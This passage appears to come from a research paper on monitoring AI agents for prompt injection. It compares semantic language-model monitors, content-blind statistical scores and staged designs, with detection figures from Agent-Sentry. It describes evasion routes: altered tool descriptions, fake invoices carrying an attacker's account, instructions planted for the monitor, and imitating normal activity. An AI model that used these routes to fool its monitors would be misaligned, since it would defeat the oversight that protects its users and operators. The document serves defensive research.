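The results of King and colleagues show that semantic monitoring will miss what a tool does without reporting it if the monitor reads only the transcript. They recorded the list of available tools once, at the start of the session, so that list would not include a tool description that an attacker changed later.

The user's request may also be too vague to show whether an action is legitimate. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that checks an agent's tool calls before they run and uses a language model to judge the most doubtful ones. In one example, a user tells the agent to pay the bill in a file. The agent has to take the account number from the file, which an attacker may have written. The language model looks for signs such as a sudden command in the middle of an invoice, but it can't reliably detect a well-made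 fake invoice that simply contains the attacker's account number.

Tests suggest that legitimate values taken from untrusted text are a common source of errors. The defence blocked 6% to 8% of harmless runs for agents that worked with GitHub issues or shop pages, where such values are often needed. For five other agents, it blocked between 0.6% and 3%.

Semantic monitoring also takes more computation, because a language model has to process the text of each session or action. Sequeira and colleagues criticise DRIFT, another defence, for using three language models to plan, check and isolate an agent's work. Zheng and colleagues run their second model in the background to avoid slowing the agent down, so its result may arrive after the data have left the machine.

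The monitor's most awkward weakness is that it reads material an attacker may have written. Brömme (2026), in *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, points out that a document can contain instructions for the monitor as well as for the agent. A compromised agent could also write such instructions into a file it is allowed to create. Each of its actions would then follow the rules, but the file's contents would interfere with the monitoring.

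Brömme recommends running the language model in isolation, with no power to change the monitor's rules, credentials or stored evidence. This limits the damage, but a manipulated model can still report that an attack is harmless. Its report should not count as independent confirmation, because it depends on text from the process under suspicion. As a related precaution, Sequeira and colleagues mark retrieved text as data and tell the judge to treat any command in it as a sign of attack. Brömme's paper presents a conceptual design without experiments, so it doesn't show how often such manipulation succeeds or how much isolation helps.

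A content-blind score avoids this problem because it doesn't process any text that could contain instructions. However, an attacker can lower the score by imitating normal activity.

### A cheap score before an expensive monitor

The two methods can work in sequence. A statistical score is cheap enough to compute for every session, and the semantic monitor then reads only the sessions with high scores. Let d<sub>1</sub> be the share of attacks that the score passes on, and d<sub>2</sub> the share of those that the semantic monitor recognises. The two stages together detect

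d = d<sub>1</sub> × d<sub>2</sub>

of all attacks. Since d<sub>2</sub> is at most 1, d can't be higher than d<sub>1</sub>. Even a perfect semantic monitor can't find an attack in a session it never reads. False alarms multiply in the same way, which is the main attraction of the design.

The effect of this limit depends on how well the first score separates attacks from harmless sessions. Suppose it has an AUROC of 0.75, the level that XGBoost reached on unfamiliar attacks with kernel features, and that the scores of attacks and harmless sessions are normally distributed with equal spread. Suppose also that the semantic monitor detects 90% of the attacks it reads and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless sessions, two invented rates that don't depend on the first score.

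| Harmless sessions passed on | Attacks passed on | Attacks detected in the end | Harmless sessions flagged in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 22% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 37% | 33% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 54% | 49% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 83% | 75% | 1% |
| 100% (no first stage) | 100% | 90% | 2% |

If the first stage forwards 10% of the harmless sessions to the semantic monitor, the monitor reads about a tenth as many sessions. With one attacked session in 1,000, the share of alarms that are real rises from 4% to 14%, but the system now finds a third of the attacks instead of nine tenths. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the operator could run the monitor on every session.

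Agent-Sentry shows that a staged design can work well when the first stage is strong. Its first stage is an XGBoost classifier that labels each proposed action as allowed, blocked or ambiguous. The system checks ambiguous actions against a list of values the agent has used before, and sends those that remain unclear to the language model. On the benchmark that Sequeira and colleagues built, the classifier alone resolved 96.1% of the actions, and only 3.1% reached the language model. The complete system stopped 96.8% of the attacks and let 96.4% of the harmless runs finish.

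No later stage reviews an action that the classifier allows, so the limit on detection applies here too. The whole system missed only 3.2% of the attacks, so the classifier must have allowed few of the harmful actions. But it had much better evidence than system-call counts. Its 17 features include whether each argument's value came from the user's request or from an untrusted source, which is close to the question of whose wishes the agent is following. New kinds of injection may be harder to stop, because the classifier learned from labelled attacks and the benchmark combines each injected instruction with many different user tasks.

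When Sequeira and colleagues replaced the classifier with hand-written patterns, the share of actions that reached the language model rose from 3% to 31%. The system still stopped 95.3% of the attacks but blocked more than a tenth of the harmless runs. A weak first stage can therefore remove much of the saving from sending fewer actions to the language model, even if few attacks get through.

The calculation in the table assumes that the semantic monitor does equally well on all the attacks that reach it. The results for the different kinds of attack make this doubtful. In an extreme case, there might be 50 attacks that copy credentials into a log and 50 that plant references, with the kernel score detecting only the credential thefts and the semantic monitor detecting only the planted references. Each method alone would find half of the attacks, but in sequence they would find none, because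 the score would pass on only the credential thefts, which the monitor can't detect.

Giving the second monitor the kernel evidence along with the transcript would reduce this problem, because its input would then include the file operations that made the session suspicious. This would not help with the planted references, which never reach the second stage. The operator would have to run both monitors on every session and respond to an alarm from either one to catch those. That would lose the saving from running the second monitor only on flagged sessions, and the operator would have to handle false alarms from both monitors.

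An addition that uses fewer resources is to send the semantic monitor a random sample of low-scoring sessions. This raises the limit on detection slightly and may reveal a kind of attack that the score misses. However, a small sample gives a poor estimate of how many attacks get through. If one session in 1,000 is attacked and the first stage works as in the 10% row, 10,000 low-scoring sessions contain about seven attacks. A 2% sample would contain 0.14 attacks on average, and usually none. Staging known attacks and counting how many the first stage passes on would measure the limit much faster, at least for those attacks.
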